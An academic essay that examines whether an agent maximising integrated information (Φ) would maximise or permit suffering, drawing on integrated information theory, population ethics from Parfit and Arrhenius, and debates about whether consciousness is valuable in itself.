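Marshall and colleagues tested this claim on a small scale. They designed a simple computer of 117 units to simulate a system of four units. The computer stored the current state of the four units in its data registers, looked up the next state in its program, and wrote the result back. It repeated this eight-step cycle indefinitely, going through the same sequence of states as the original system.

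The four original units formed a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole had a φ_s of zero and broke up into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less, so their combined Φ was at most 144. Grouping the computer's parts into larger units did not reproduce the original structure.

The researchers then had the computer simulate a different four-unit system. The new system's structure was very different from the first one's, but the computer's own structures remained small and simple. The researchers attribute this to bottlenecks, where signals between large parts of the machine have to pass through a few components. They analysed only this small computer, but they expect the result to hold at any size because a bigger computer with the same layout would have the same bottlenecks.

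On this view, the software makes no difference, because Φ depends on how the physical parts affect one another. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that a silicon brain with a causal structure like that of a natural brain would be conscious in the same sense as a person. Marshall and colleagues limit their conclusion to conventional computers. They propose studying neuromorphic chips, whose layout imitates nervous systems, and quantum machines, either of which might support a high Φ.

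A Φ-maximiser that accepted IIT would place no value on simulated minds, whether happy or suffering. It would dismantle data centres and use the material to build hardware whose physical connections give it high Φ.

### Awake in agony or anaesthetised

An agent that cannot build giant grids would have to choose among the creatures that already exist. Suppose a patient needs an operation, and the only options are general anaesthesia and surgery while fully awake. The operation will be equally successful either way, and the patient will not remember it.

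A Φ-maximiser would choose surgery without general anaesthetic. Under deep general anaesthesia a patient has little or no experience, which IIT explains as the loss of the large complex that normally supports consciousness. Small complexes may remain, but Tononi and Boly call them "ontological dust" and do not consider them conscious in any meaningful way. A patient who is awake has a large complex and therefore a high Φ, perhaps mostly from the experience of the room and the body, with some from the pain.

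The perturbational complexity index, which falls under anaesthesia, indirectly supports the ranking. The index is high only when a magnetic pulse affects many regions of the brain and those regions respond differently. Marshall and colleagues consider the index a success for IIT, which had predicted that consciousness needs both. They give the same explanation for why a person can lose consciousness during a seizure, when much of the brain may be active and strongly connected but all of it does the same thing.

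But Zaeemzadeh and Tononi describe such clinical measures as crude proxies for φ_s, not for Φ. The index is evidence about whether a large complex exists, but it does not show how many distinctions and relations the complex has. The surgical example does not need a measurement. If the anaesthetised patient has no experience and the awake patient has some, IIT assigns more Φ to the awake patient.

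The agent in this example favours having an experience over not having one. It would also object to dreamless sleep after a pleasant day, so the example does not show that it likes pain. But for people in agony, its preference rules out unconsciousness, which is one of the main forms of relief.

### Whether Φ rises with pain or with pleasure

Agony is easy to compare with unconsciousness, which has almost no Φ, but much harder to compare with pleasure, because both patients are awake and either could plausibly have more Φ. Severe pain might crowd out everything else and leave a person with fewer distinctions, or it might spread through the experience of the body and add relations everywhere. Michael Johnson, who proposed the symmetry theory of valence, has claimed that bliss lowers Φ.

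Valence may also make little difference to Φ. Haun and Tononi observe that people spend much of their conscious life aware of their body and their surroundings in space. If the structure of spatial experience supplies most of Φ, a good mood and a bad one could have nearly the same Φ. This is a guess based on the theory, not a finding.

If researchers measured the complexity index in volunteers during pain and during pleasure and found that it was higher in pain, this would not settle whether Φ is higher in pain. Pain makes people alert, so the difference might reflect alertness unless the pleasant experience was equally arousing. The pulse also tests how the brain can respond, which may hardly change from one experience to another while a person is awake. And a higher φ_s would not imply a higher Φ, because the two can vary separately. Studies of depression or meditation that used the same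 index would have the same problems, and depressed people and experienced meditators may also differ from others in more than how they feel.

### When maximising Φ would maximise suffering

The claim that maximising Φ would maximise suffering requires all of the following to be true:

- Φ measures the amount of experience, and it has a definite value for the systems that the agent could build. Otherwise the agent might fill the world with circuits that feel nothing.
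- The systems with the highest Φ can suffer.
- Of all the arrangements within the agent's power, the one with the most Φ is also the one with the most suffering.

The last condition is very demanding because, even if pain adds to Φ, something else might add more. Suppose the agent can turn the same matter into minds in agony with a total Φ of 10,000, minds in bliss with a total of 9,000, or a neutral grid with a total of a million. It will build the grid, and there will be no suffering, even though agony has more Φ than bliss. The figures are invented, but the work on upper bounds and on grids gives some reason to expect an ordering of this kind.

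The condition would be easier to meet if the agent could change only how existing people feel. It would then be met if the human state with the most Φ were also the most painful one. This is possible, but there is no good evidence for it.

The claim that maximising Φ would permit suffering requires only that a bad experience sometimes has at least as much Φ as the available alternative. If IIT is correct, the surgical patient is such a case, even if the arrangement of matter with the most Φ would contain no pain. An agent with limited means may never reach that arrangement, and until it does, it will have a reason to keep people conscious whatever they are going through.

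## How totals of consciousness rank happy and suffering populations

The surgical patient exists whichever option the agent chooses. Other decisions affect how many people there will be, and a Φ-maximiser then has to combine the Φ of different people into one score. The simplest way is to add up each person's Φ. This is a total-consciousness objective, a rule that ranks outcomes by the total amount of consciousness in them, measured here by Φ.

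### Ten billion happy people and a hundred billion in torment

Suppose population A consists of 10 billion happy people and population B consists of 100 billion people in torment. For simplicity, everyone lives equally long and has a constant Φ of 1 on an arbitrary scale, so a rule can score whole lives instead of moments. On an invented scale of valence from −10 to +10, lives in A average +5 and lives in B average −9.

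Total Φ is 10 billion in A and 100 billion in B, so B scores ten times as high. Total happiness is a signed objective, which counts good experience as positive and bad experience as negative. On that measure, A scores +50 billion and B scores −900 billion.

Nobody has measured whether someone in torment can have as much Φ as someone happy, but the ranking does not require the two to be equal. B has ten times as many people as A, so it scores higher as long as each person in B has more than a tenth of the Φ of a person in A.

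Taking the average instead of the total removes B's advantage in numbers, but the average Φ is 1 in both populations, so the agent would be indifferent between them. It would also be indifferent if it compared only the highest Φ of any single person. Both rules rank the populations wrongly if B is replaced by population C, which is the same except that everyone in it has a Φ of 1.1.

| Rule | A: 10 billion happy | B: 100 billion in torment | C: as B, with more Φ | Verdict |
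|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Φ | 10 billion | 100 billion | 110 billion | C best, then B, then A |
| Average Φ | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | C best, A and B tied |
| Highest single Φ | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | C best, A and B tied |
| Total happiness | +50 billion | −900 billion | −900 billion | A best, B and C tied |

A universe containing a single tormented person with a Φ of 1.1 would also rank above A on both average and highest Φ, since neither depends on the number of people.

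Even average happiness can rank populations implausibly. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines two hells. In Hell One, ten innocent people each suffer great agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million innocent people each suffer equally great agony for fifty years minus a day. Hell One ranks as worse on average happiness because each person there suffers a day longer, even though Hell Two contains nearly a million times as much suffering.

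If everyone in the two hells has the same Φ at every moment, the average amount of consciousness per life is slightly higher in Hell One. An agent that maximised this average would therefore prefer Hell One. Most people would agree that Hell Two is worse, but the agent would prefer Hell One because each person there is conscious for an extra day, even though that day is spent in agony. An agent that maximised the total would prefer Hell Two, which contains nearly a million times as much consciousness.

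### Adding a tormented life

The result for B is not peculiar to the numbers chosen. Take any population of n people whose total is

T = Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φₙ

If one person in torment is added and everyone else's experience stays the same, the total changes from T to T + Φₙ₊₁. Because the new person is conscious, Φₙ₊₁ is greater than zero. Adding a tormented life therefore always raises total Φ, however severe the torment.

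If populations are ranked by total Φ, a large enough number of tormented people will outrank any happy population. If the happy population has a total Φ of T and each tormented person has a Φ of t, more than T/t tormented people are enough.

This violates what Gustaf Arrhenius calls the Negative Mere Addition Principle in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000). Welfare here means how well a life goes for the person living it, and it is negative if the life is worse than one with nothing good or bad in it. Under the principle, adding people with negative welfare to any population makes it worse if the welfare of those already in it is unaffected. Arrhenius describes the principle as uncontroversial.

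The principle covers every population, so a single case where the new person doesn't affect the Φ of the others is enough to violate it. This is true even though in other cases the new person might lower the Φ of the others, perhaps by distracting them, and the total could fall.

Some theories based on welfare also violate the principle, though in fewer cases. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average welfare by a factor that rises with population size and gradually levels off. Arrhenius shows that in a world where everyone is already miserable, adding people who are less miserable can raise the score, because it brings the average closer to zero. Adding miserable people to a happy world lowers Ng's score, but adding them to either world raises total Φ.

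Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, compares a happy world, A, with "A + Hell", which contains the same happy people and a separate group of innocent people whose lives are much worse than nothing. These people would kill themselves if their torturers did not prevent it. Parfit expects everyone to agree that A + Hell is worse than A, and he uses the case as common ground before turning to harder comparisons. A Φ-maximiser would wrongly rank A + Hell above A, because the tortured people add to the total Φ.

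### The repugnant, very repugnant and sadistic conclusions

Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is the most famous of several objections to adding up happiness in population ethics, the field that compares populations of different sizes. Arrhenius (2013), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, reproduces Parfit's 1984 wording: for any possible population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, there must be some much larger imaginable population that would be better, other things being equal, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living".

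Ranking populations by total happiness leads to this conclusion. The 10 billion people in A total +50 billion. A trillion people whose lives average +0.1 total +100 billion, so they rank higher. Parfit pictures their lives as painless but drab, with nothing but muzak and potatoes. Many people find it hard to believe that such a world would be better, even though nobody in it suffers.

In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) describes the Very Repugnant Conclusion, a version of the Repugnant Conclusion that includes suffering. According to this conclusion, other things being equal, for any perfectly equal population with very high welfare and any number of lives with very negative welfare, there is a better population that consists of those negative lives and lives with very low positive welfare.

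Ranking populations by total happiness implies this too. The 100 billion people of population B contribute −900 billion. Adding 9.6 trillion people at +0.1 each contributes +960 billion, bringing the total to +60 billion, which is higher than A's +50 billion. Arrhenius finds this much harder to accept than Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Someone could accept Parfit's conclusion and still reject this one by giving suffering more weight than happiness.

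Total Φ implies both conclusions, because the larger population only needs more Φ to rank higher. It also ranks B above A when B contains no good lives at all. Torment lowers the combined population's total happiness, so 9.6 trillion mildly pleasant lives have to outweigh it, and more torment would require more of those lives. Ranking by total Φ instead counts the torment in the population's favour, because it adds Φ. Without the 100 billion tormented people, total happiness would be 900 billion higher and total Φ would be 100 billion lower.

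Arrhenius's Sadistic Conclusion is that it can be better to add people with negative welfare to a population than people with positive welfare, when the additions don't affect the original people's welfare. His example uses Ng's theory, with the factor for population size set to level off at a particular rate. A single person with a welfare of 100 gives a score of 100. Adding two people with a welfare of +1 each lowers the score to about 92, while adding one person with a welfare of −1 lowers it only to about 94, so adding the unhappy person scores higher under the theory.

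Under Ng's theory, both additions are losses, and the smaller loss is better. Total Φ implies the Sadistic Conclusion in a different way, because adding the unhappy person counts as an improvement. If everyone has a Φ of 1, total Φ ranks adding two people in torment above adding one happy person, and adding one person in torment above adding nobody.

A defender of total Φ could reply that every way of ranking populations has some unwelcome implication. This is partly supported by Arrhenius's proof that any complete ranking based only on welfare, if it meets three modest conditions, has at least one of three bad results: the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, or sometimes ranking a perfectly equal population below an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

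But total Φ fails one of the modest conditions, the Dominance Principle. Under this principle, if two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better. Arrhenius considers it part of any reasonable ranking based on welfare. Yet total Φ ranks 10 billion people in torment with a Φ of 1.1 each above 10 billion happy people with a Φ of 1 each. It gives the wrong answer because it leaves out happiness, even though this case involves none of the trade-offs found in the hard cases of population ethics, such as between how many people there are and how well off they are.

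The defender might say that consciousness is valuable in addition to welfare, so a principle about welfare alone shouldn't decide between populations that differ in Φ. Arrhenius anticipates a similar reply from people who value liberty as well as welfare, and suggests applying the principles only to populations that are equal in every other value. If both populations of 10 billion have a Φ of 1 per person, someone who values happiness and consciousness will prefer the happy one. A Φ-maximiser will be indifferent, because it doesn't value happiness. The objection therefore applies to making Φ the only value, but leaves open whether Φ is one value among several.

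### One enormous mind

So far, everyone has had roughly the same Φ, but Φ can grow much faster than the number of units in a system. Suppose, as an invented example, that it grew only with the square of a mind's size. A mind as large as 100,000 human brains would then have as much Φ as 10 billion people. If Φ instead doubled with every additional 1 per cent of a brain, another invented rate, a mind 34 per cent larger than a human one would have about 17 billion times a human's Φ and would outrank all of population A.

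Zaeemzadeh and Tononi calculated upper bounds, which don't establish whether any complex has a Φ that grows so quickly. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proved that some do. The units are arranged in a circle, and each turns on when exactly one or all three of itself and its next two clockwise neighbours are on. When every unit is on, Φ exceeds 2.6 × 10⁷ for 20 units and 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ for 40. The circle stays in this state if nothing disturbs it.

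Φ is so large because every run of three or more neighbouring units contributes a distinction. Many of these runs overlap, and every set of two or more runs with a unit in common forms a relation. Mayeux checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The bound applies only to the state in which every unit is on.

Humanity could still outrank the 40 units. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi conjecture that a densely connected region at the back of the human cortex has a "hyper-astronomical" Φ, in which case one person might have far more than 10⁴⁶. But if Φ varies this much between systems, a population's total may depend almost entirely on its most conscious member. If one mind had a Φ of 10²⁰ and 10 billion people had a Φ of 1 each, that mind would account for all but one part in 10 billion of the total. Ranking populations by total Φ would then give nearly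 the same order as ranking them by their highest single Φ.

In 1974, Robert Nozick raised a similar objection to maximising happiness. He imagined a utility monster that gains more happiness from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Maximising total happiness would require people to give the monster everything they have. Nozick thought it unacceptable that everyone should "be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

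Parfit did not think this was a good objection. The monster's life would have to be millions of times more worth living than anyone else's, and we cannot imagine such a life even dimly. He thought we can't test a moral principle on a case we can't imagine. He considered Population Z, his name for the vast population with muzak and potatoes, a better test. It is also a kind of utility monster, but we can imagine it by picturing one drab life and then a great many of them.

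I don't think Parfit's reply protects the Φ-maximiser, even though an experience with 10²⁰ times the Φ of a person's is just as hard to imagine as the life of Nozick's monster. To judge whether the monster deserves everyone's resources, we need some idea of how wonderful its life is. But a mind with enormous Φ could be in torment, and we don't need to imagine the full extent of its experience to know that this is no reason to give it everything. The Φ-maximiser would still take food from 10 billion happy people to sustain that mind, even if it would rather not exist.

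Pointing out that nobody can build such a mind would not help either. Parfit considers someone who cares only about preventing suffering, and whose view therefore implies that painlessly destroying all life on Earth would be best. If that person firmly believes that this destruction would be very bad, they can't defend their view by saying that nobody can bring it about, because the view still implies that we should regret being unable to.

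An agent could limit the influence of huge minds by compressing each person's Φ before adding, for example by summing log₂(1 + Φ). Someone with a Φ of 1 still counts as 1, but a mind with a Φ of 10²⁰ counts as only about 66. B still scores ten times as high as A, because the logarithm is positive for everyone. Compression might not even remove the preference for large minds. In Mayeux's circles, the logarithm of Φ grows roughly with the square of the number of units, so the agent would still score higher with one sufficiently large circle than with many small ones made from the same units.

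Another option is to cap the total. If Φ beyond 5 billion added nothing, A and B would tie, and so would any two populations that reached the cap, however much their members suffered. Parfit considers a similar limit on the badness of suffering, beyond which it would not be bad at all for more people to endure extreme agony. He rejects this limit because he finds it much less plausible than the Repugnant Conclusion.

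### Thresholds, tie-breaks and weights

A Φ threshold doesn't help to distinguish A from B, though one might be sensible for deciding what counts as a conscious being, since IIT assigns a little Φ to very simple systems. If the threshold is 0.5, everyone in both populations counts and B still ranks higher. If it is 1.05, nobody in A counts but everyone in C does, so the tormented population ranks higher, by 110 billion to zero.

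An agent could instead subtract a threshold from each person's Φ, so that anyone with a Φ below the threshold lowers the total. With a threshold of 2, A scores −10 billion and B scores −100 billion. A ranks first only because it has fewer people. One billion people in torment, each with a Φ of 1, would score −1 billion and rank above A. Adding a tormented person with a Φ of 3 to any population would raise its score by 1.

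This version resembles critical-level utilitarianism, which subtracts a fixed positive amount from each person's welfare before adding up. The theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because barely good lives count as negative. But Arrhenius shows that it implies both the Sadistic Conclusion and the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. Under the stronger one, for any population whose members all have negative welfare, there is a worse population whose members all have positive welfare, such as a large enough number of people just below the critical level.

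Parfit (2016) considers the word "sadistic" unfair, because people who accept a critical level would still regret the existence of those who suffer. He still can't see how the view could be true. This defence is weaker for a threshold on Φ, because an agent that cares only about Φ has no reason to regret suffering.

Ranking populations by total happiness and using Φ only to break ties works much better. A then ranks far above B, and Φ matters only when two populations have exactly the same total happiness, which would rarely happen outside invented examples. In the table, B and C are tied on happiness, so the agent would choose C, where the people in torment have more Φ. That is an improvement only if consciousness is good however it feels. The rule also leads to the Repugnant and Very Repugnant Conclusions, because it ranks by total happiness first. If Φ came first and happiness broke the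 ties, B would still rank above A, because B has more total Φ.

Φ could also serve as a weight on welfare. Multiplying each person's valence by their Φ leaves A at +50 billion and B at −900 billion but lowers C to −990 billion, so more Φ now makes torment worse. The agent would no longer be maximising Φ, because Φ would only determine how much each person's welfare counts.

Heyman (2021), in *Information Utilitarianism*, makes a related proposal that does not use Φ. He worries that a superintelligent agent maximising happiness would fill the universe with copies of one optimally happy being. He therefore suggests valuing happy experiences by the information they contain jointly, so that repetition adds very little. For example, describing both *Hamlet* and a version in which the hero is named Bob takes hardly more information than describing one of them, because the second description can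 refer to the first. In this proposal, information has value only as a measure of happy experience.

If the same discount applied to suffering, and all 100 billion people in B had exactly the same torment, their suffering would together count for little more than one person's. This conflicts with Parfit's view that another person in extreme agony is always just as bad, however many others are already suffering. Multiplying each person's valence by their Φ and then adding the results is consistent with his view, because each person's suffering counts in full.

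## Whether consciousness is good however it feels

A defender of ranking outcomes by Φ can argue that being conscious is good in itself, whatever the experience is like. A patient in pain would then still have something of value that an anaesthetised patient lacks, and an agent that counts only the amount of consciousness would at least be counting something good. Several philosophers have held views of this kind, and Thomas Nagel's is the best known.

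### What remains when good and bad are set aside

In *Mortal Questions* (1979), Nagel discusses why death is bad for the person who dies, which depends on life being good for that person. He observes that some elements of experience make life better and others make it worse. He claims that what remains when both are set aside is "emphatically positive" rather than neutral. In his view, life can therefore be worth living even when the bad elements are plentiful and the good ones too few to outweigh them, because experience itself adds positive weight.

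Nagel offers this to explain what people mean when they say that it is good simply to be alive, even while going through something terrible. He limits the claim to a life's value for the person living it, and leaves aside its value to others and its objective value. An agent that ranks whole worlds would need a further argument to get from a life's value for that person to its objective value.

### Forty-eight questions about value

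Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness*, counts at least 48 things that "Is consciousness valuable?" can mean. He begins with four kinds of value: epistemic (concerning truth and knowledge), prudential (what makes a life good for the one living it), moral, and aesthetic. Consciousness might have each kind intrinsically or only as a means to something else, which makes eight questions.

The word "consciousness" is ambiguous too. It can mean subjective experience or the availability of information throughout a cognitive system. Experience comes in several kinds, such as perception, thought, and pleasure and pain, so we can ask about experience itself or about one kind of it. That makes sixteen questions about experience and eight about availability. Consciousness might also be the whole basis of a value or only part of it, which doubles the total from 24 to 48.

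One of Kriegel's examples shows why the kinds of value need to be kept separate. You wake up in a pitch-dark room and a voice asks whether you believe there is a chair in it. The reasonable response is to suspend judgement. Then the lights come on, you see a chair, and it becomes reasonable to believe one is there. Kriegel suggests that the visual experience itself makes the belief reasonable. Presumably this would be true even if you had a terrible toothache, so an unpleasant experience can keep its epistemic value. But Kriegel holds that epistemic and ethical value have no common scale, so the epistemic value of seeing the chair could not make up for the badness of the toothache.

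To defend a Φ-maximiser, one has to claim that subjective experience as such has intrinsic value, either prudential or moral. It is not enough that consciousness is necessary for value. Some philosophers hold that a world without consciousness would contain nothing of value, which Kriegel considers close to the most ambitious claim anyone can make on the subject. Even if they are right, some conscious states could still be bad.

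### Lee's case for neutrality

Lee (2018) examines this claim in *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?* He calls its supporters positive theorists. They think that every experience has some value just because it is conscious, although how bad it feels may outweigh that value. Neutral theorists, including Lee, think that consciousness makes good and bad experiences possible but is neither good nor bad in itself.

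He starts with an argument from the philosopher William Seager, in which the devil offers to make you the richest and most successful person on the planet in exchange for all your consciousness. Nobody would notice the change, because you would become what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. Seager thinks that accepting would amount to dying, and concludes that consciousness is intrinsically valuable.

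Lee replies that the example only shows that some experiences are worth having. If that were enough to make consciousness valuable in itself, existence would be valuable in itself too, since some ways of existing are good. Consciousness would also be bad in itself, since some experiences are terrible. Kriegel gives a similar example. If fish and birds were valuable but mammals were not, being an animal would not be valuable as such.

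Lee next argues from symmetry. He imagines Hell, a world whose inhabitants know only pain, fear, despair and failure. A philosopher there might conclude that consciousness is intrinsically bad and that zombies are lucky. We would think this philosopher had generalised from an unfortunate sample, but positive theorists then have to explain why their own inference is any better. Knowledge and beauty don't raise this problem, because it is hard to think of a kind of knowledge or beauty that is bad for its own sake, whereas unpleasant experiences are as typical of consciousness as pleasant ones.

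A positive theorist might compare consciousness to achievement. Some philosophers see a little value in achieving even something bad, such as murdering a cat. Lee expects that anyone who doubts that consciousness has this kind of value will doubt it about achievement too. Others point out that consciousness is marvellous and mysterious, and that without it there would be no points of view. Lee answers that a thinker in antiquity could have said much the same about light, which is marvellous, lets us see and keeps the world from being dark. Yet few people would conclude for those reasons that light is good in itself.

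Lee thinks positive theorists' best argument is an appeal to intuition, and he designs cases to isolate that intuition. Each case compares two worlds with one creature in each. The creatures are as alike as possible, except that only one is conscious.

In the neutral case, one world contains a conscious creature that experiences a slight brightness and nothing else, and the other contains a creature in permanent dreamless sleep. Lee finds it hard to see why the first world would be better. He warns that people may prefer it without judging that it contains more value, as they might prefer a universe full of light to a dark one.

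In the pain case, the conscious creature feels only pain. Positive theorists can work out how much they think consciousness is worth by adjusting the pain until the two worlds seem equally good. If someone considers the worlds equal when the pain is an intense migraine, they think consciousness is as good as the migraine is bad. On that view, feeling only a milder pain would be better than having no experience at all.

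Lee finds this implausible. Few people would say that a dental patient is better off conscious during a painful root canal, and the claim is no more plausible if the root canal lasts the patient's whole life. He grants that a terminally ill person in permanent pain may have good reasons to stay conscious, such as memories, company or satisfaction with their accomplishments. But these are other kinds of goods, and he excludes them from the case so that only consciousness and pain remain.

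Lee considers two ways of avoiding this result. The first is to say that the value of consciousness and the badness of pain can't be compared. But if the creature is in excruciating pain and overwhelmed with anxiety, it seems obvious which world is worse. The second is to say that pain cancels the value of consciousness, just as some think pleasure loses its value when someone takes it in another person's misfortune. He replies that such pleasure is an exception among pleasures, whereas unpleasant experience is not an exception among experiences.

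A positive theorist could instead hold that consciousness has so little value that even the faintest, briefest pain outweighs it. This avoids the root canal problem but doesn't help a Φ-maximiser, which would have to treat every pain as more important than the consciousness that comes with it.

Lee's final version, which he considers the most attractive, is that the value of consciousness increases with its amount, so a fly's consciousness might be worth very little and a person's a great deal. But nobody agrees on how to measure the amount, or even whether measuring it makes sense. Lee suggests counting the basic experiences that make up a whole experience, or the number of ways in which a creature's experience can vary. He mentions integrated information theory in a footnote but does not pursue it, because he finds it unclear what Φ measures.

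If IIT is correct, Φ is the measure that this version needs. The best defence of a Φ-maximiser is therefore that consciousness is good as such, and that its value is proportional to Φ. But Lee asks whether a creature could be in such terrible pain that it would be better off unconscious, however conscious it was. If not, then terrible suffering with nothing good to make up for it is sometimes better than no experience. If so, he argues, the value of consciousness must have a limit, and beyond some point an increase in Φ would add almost no value.

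None of this refutes the view that the creature's experience of faint brightness has value. Lee reports that some people he has talked to find the neutral view obvious, while others find the positive view more intuitive.

### "The only existence worth being"

Tononi, who founded IIT, sometimes sounds like a positive theorist. He and Boly begin their overview by describing consciousness as "the only existence worth being", because without it there would be nothing at all. They quote the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who compared a world without consciousness to a play performed before empty benches. In a note, they add that unconscious things such as planets are real but exist only for something else, while a conscious being exists for itself.

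The closing part of the overview describes four ways in which science seems to have diminished human beings: we are specks in a far corner of the universe, we are biological machines, we are products of chance and natural selection, and artificial intelligence may soon surpass us. According to the overview, this picture can lead to a sense of meaninglessness, and IIT reverses it. On the IIT view, human consciousness, measured by its Φ-structure and Φ, is probably the largest kind of entity we know of, however small a body is next to a star. People, not their neurons, have reasons, values and free will, and they shape who they become through their own actions. Even a superintelligent machine would be a tool that exists only for us.

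These claims are mainly about what exists and how much of it there is. They include some value judgements, since "worth being" is praise and the closing part is meant to restore a sense of significance. But Tononi and Boly do not say that more Φ makes an outcome better, or that anyone should try to increase it. Nor do they compare the worth of agony with that of bliss or unconsciousness. They describe values as existing within a mind, like purposes and reasons, not as something Φ measures.

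Even if "the only existence worth being" is a claim about value, it need not imply that every experience is valuable. Someone who says that books are the only presents worth giving doesn't mean that every book is worth giving.

Someone defending a Φ-maximiser could add the premise that whatever exists more is better. In *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?*, the philosopher Timothy Sprigge has a similar starting point, that to be is to be experienced, but reaches a different conclusion. He argues that if this is true of goodness, then to be good is to be felt as good, which is very close to being pleasurable, and that badness is close to pain for the same reason.

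Sprigge also argues that anything intrinsically good must attract the will. We tend to want an experience to happen if we believe it would be pleasurable, and not to happen if we believe it would be painful. He thinks this is a necessary truth, and that no species could pursue pain and avoid pleasure. In his view, other people's pain moves us less than our own partly because we only half grasp that it is real. So Sprigge can agree that agony exists as fully as bliss does and still consider the agony bad.

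### Vulcans

If pleasure and pain are the only things that matter, a conscious being that felt neither would not matter. David Chalmers tests this in *Reality+* (2022) by imagining Vulcans, named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek* but more extreme. They see, hear and think, but never feel pleasure, pain or any other positive or negative state. They may still want to advance science or help those around them, although succeeding gives them no pleasure.

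Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work, and wrong to kill a planet of Vulcans to save one ordinary human. To test whether this is only because the Vulcans want to go on living, he imagines a Vulcan that doesn't care whether it lives or dies, and he reaches the same conclusion.

In a later article, *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers adds an argument about people whose feelings are very weak. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why losing the last trace of feeling should make an enormous difference. If they matter much less, then real people with a narrow emotional range would seem to matter less too, which Chalmers finds obviously false.

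His conclusion is about moral status, meaning whether a being matters for its own sake in moral decisions, and not about whether its experiences are good. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell separates the two in a blog post, *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020). He is inclined to think that a Vulcan's life contains nothing good or bad in itself, but he also thinks we would have strong moral reasons to give Vulcans the capacity for feeling if we could. On this view, lacking good experiences is itself a misfortune for a being that matters.

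Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can be good or bad for it. Vulcans who set and pursue their own goals might have it. This could explain why it is wrong to kill a Vulcan without implying that it would be good to create a billion more, which a Φ-maximiser would want to do if Vulcans had a high Φ.

Other philosophers deny that Vulcans have moral status. Declan Smithies suggests that we are confusing moral status with the importance a forest has because of its effects on others. Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan would be about as bad even if nobody else were affected. Smithies also argues that a being without feelings has no good reason to do anything. He compares Vulcans to Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on radios without wanting to hear the news or enjoy the music. Chalmers answers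 that Vulcans are not like this man, because they act on judgements about what is important.

Luke Roelofs proposes, as a compromise, that a being has moral status if it has conscious states that motivate it, whether or not they are feelings. Vulcans would have moral status on this view. Chalmers finds it much better than requiring pleasure or pain, but he worries that it would exclude a being that only thought about mathematics and had no motivation to act.

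The hardest case for Chalmers is a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. Smithies thinks it clearly lacks moral status, since it has no interests and nobody can make its life go better or worse. He appeals to Peter Railton's principle that what is good for someone must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. Chalmers is not inclined to accept the principle and leans towards giving the blob some moral status, but he is unsure. He thinks thought and agency make the Vulcan case convincing.

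The blob is almost the same as the creature in Lee's neutral case. It is a better test than a Vulcan of whether consciousness matters as such, because it has so little besides consciousness. Chalmers's intuition is also weakest for the blob. The systems a Φ-maximiser would build may be more like the blob than like a Vulcan, since a large grid might experience nothing except space.

Chalmers still says that suffering and happiness make a big difference to how good or bad a life is, and he would not choose to become a Vulcan. He warns that building AI systems that suffer enormously could be a moral catastrophe.

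### How much consciousness would have to be worth

A simple formula makes it possible to say exactly what the defender of a Φ-maximiser needs. Suppose that the value of an experience is

value = Φ × (a + v)

where v is its valence, on the invented scale from −10 to +10, and a is the value of consciousness as such. Whether anyone could measure v is a separate problem. For a neutral theorist a is zero, for a positive theorist it is above zero, and for Lee's philosopher in Hell it is below zero.

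If a is 1 and v is −3, then a + v is −2 and the experience is bad, even though consciousness is good in itself. With a Φ of 400, the experience has a value of −800. Doubling Φ lowers that value to −1,600, so more consciousness makes this experience worse.

The table applies the formula to the pleasant morning, the nausea and the agony from the earlier example, and to unconsciousness, where Φ is assumed to be zero.

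| Experience | Φ | v | Value if a = 0 | Value if a = 1 | Value if a = 11 | Value if a = 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant morning | 400 | +5 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 6,400 | 2,402,000 |
| Nausea | 400 | −5 | −2,000 | −1,600 | 2,400 | 2,398,000 |
| Agony | 401 | −9 | −3,609 | −3,208 | 802 | 2,402,391 |
| Unconsciousness | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A Φ-maximiser always prefers an experience to unconsciousness. The formula gives the same ranking only if a + v is above zero for every possible experience. Since the worst agony has a valence of −10, a has to be greater than 10, which means the value of simply being conscious must outweigh the worst possible suffering. Anyone who accepts this must also accept that, if nothing else is at stake, it is better to be awake during surgery than anaesthetised, however much it hurts.

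But this is only enough to make every experience better than none. When a is 11, the pleasant morning is worth about eight times as much as the agony, yet a Φ-maximiser would still choose the agony because its Φ is higher by 1. That choice would be right only if a were greater than 5,609, which is over 560 times the value the scale assigns to the greatest bliss. A Φ-maximiser would also be indifferent between the pleasant morning and the nausea, because they have the same Φ. No value of a would make this right, since the pleasant morning is worth 4,000 more in every column.

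The formula assumes that pain becomes worse as Φ increases. Lee's discussion suggests a different one, in which only the value of consciousness grows:

value = (a × Φ) + v

Adding a × Φ to valence is more favourable to a Φ-maximiser. If a is 0.01, an agony with a valence of −9 has a value of −5 when Φ is 400, but +1 when Φ is 1,000. With enough Φ, any suffering becomes worthwhile, which is the first side of Lee's dilemma. The product avoids the dilemma, because a bad experience stays bad however large Φ becomes, and the value of consciousness needs no upper limit. Under either formula, though, if two experiences have equal Φ, the one that feels better is more valuable.

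Giving Vulcans about as much value as humans does not require a to be anywhere near large enough to make agony good. Chalmers judges that a Vulcan matters about as much as a human. Suppose we treat this as a judgement about value, which goes beyond what he says. If a is 5 and an ordinary human has an average valence of +1, a Vulcan with the same Φ is worth five-sixths as much as the human, which is roughly equal. An agony with a valence of −9 is still bad, because a + v is −4.

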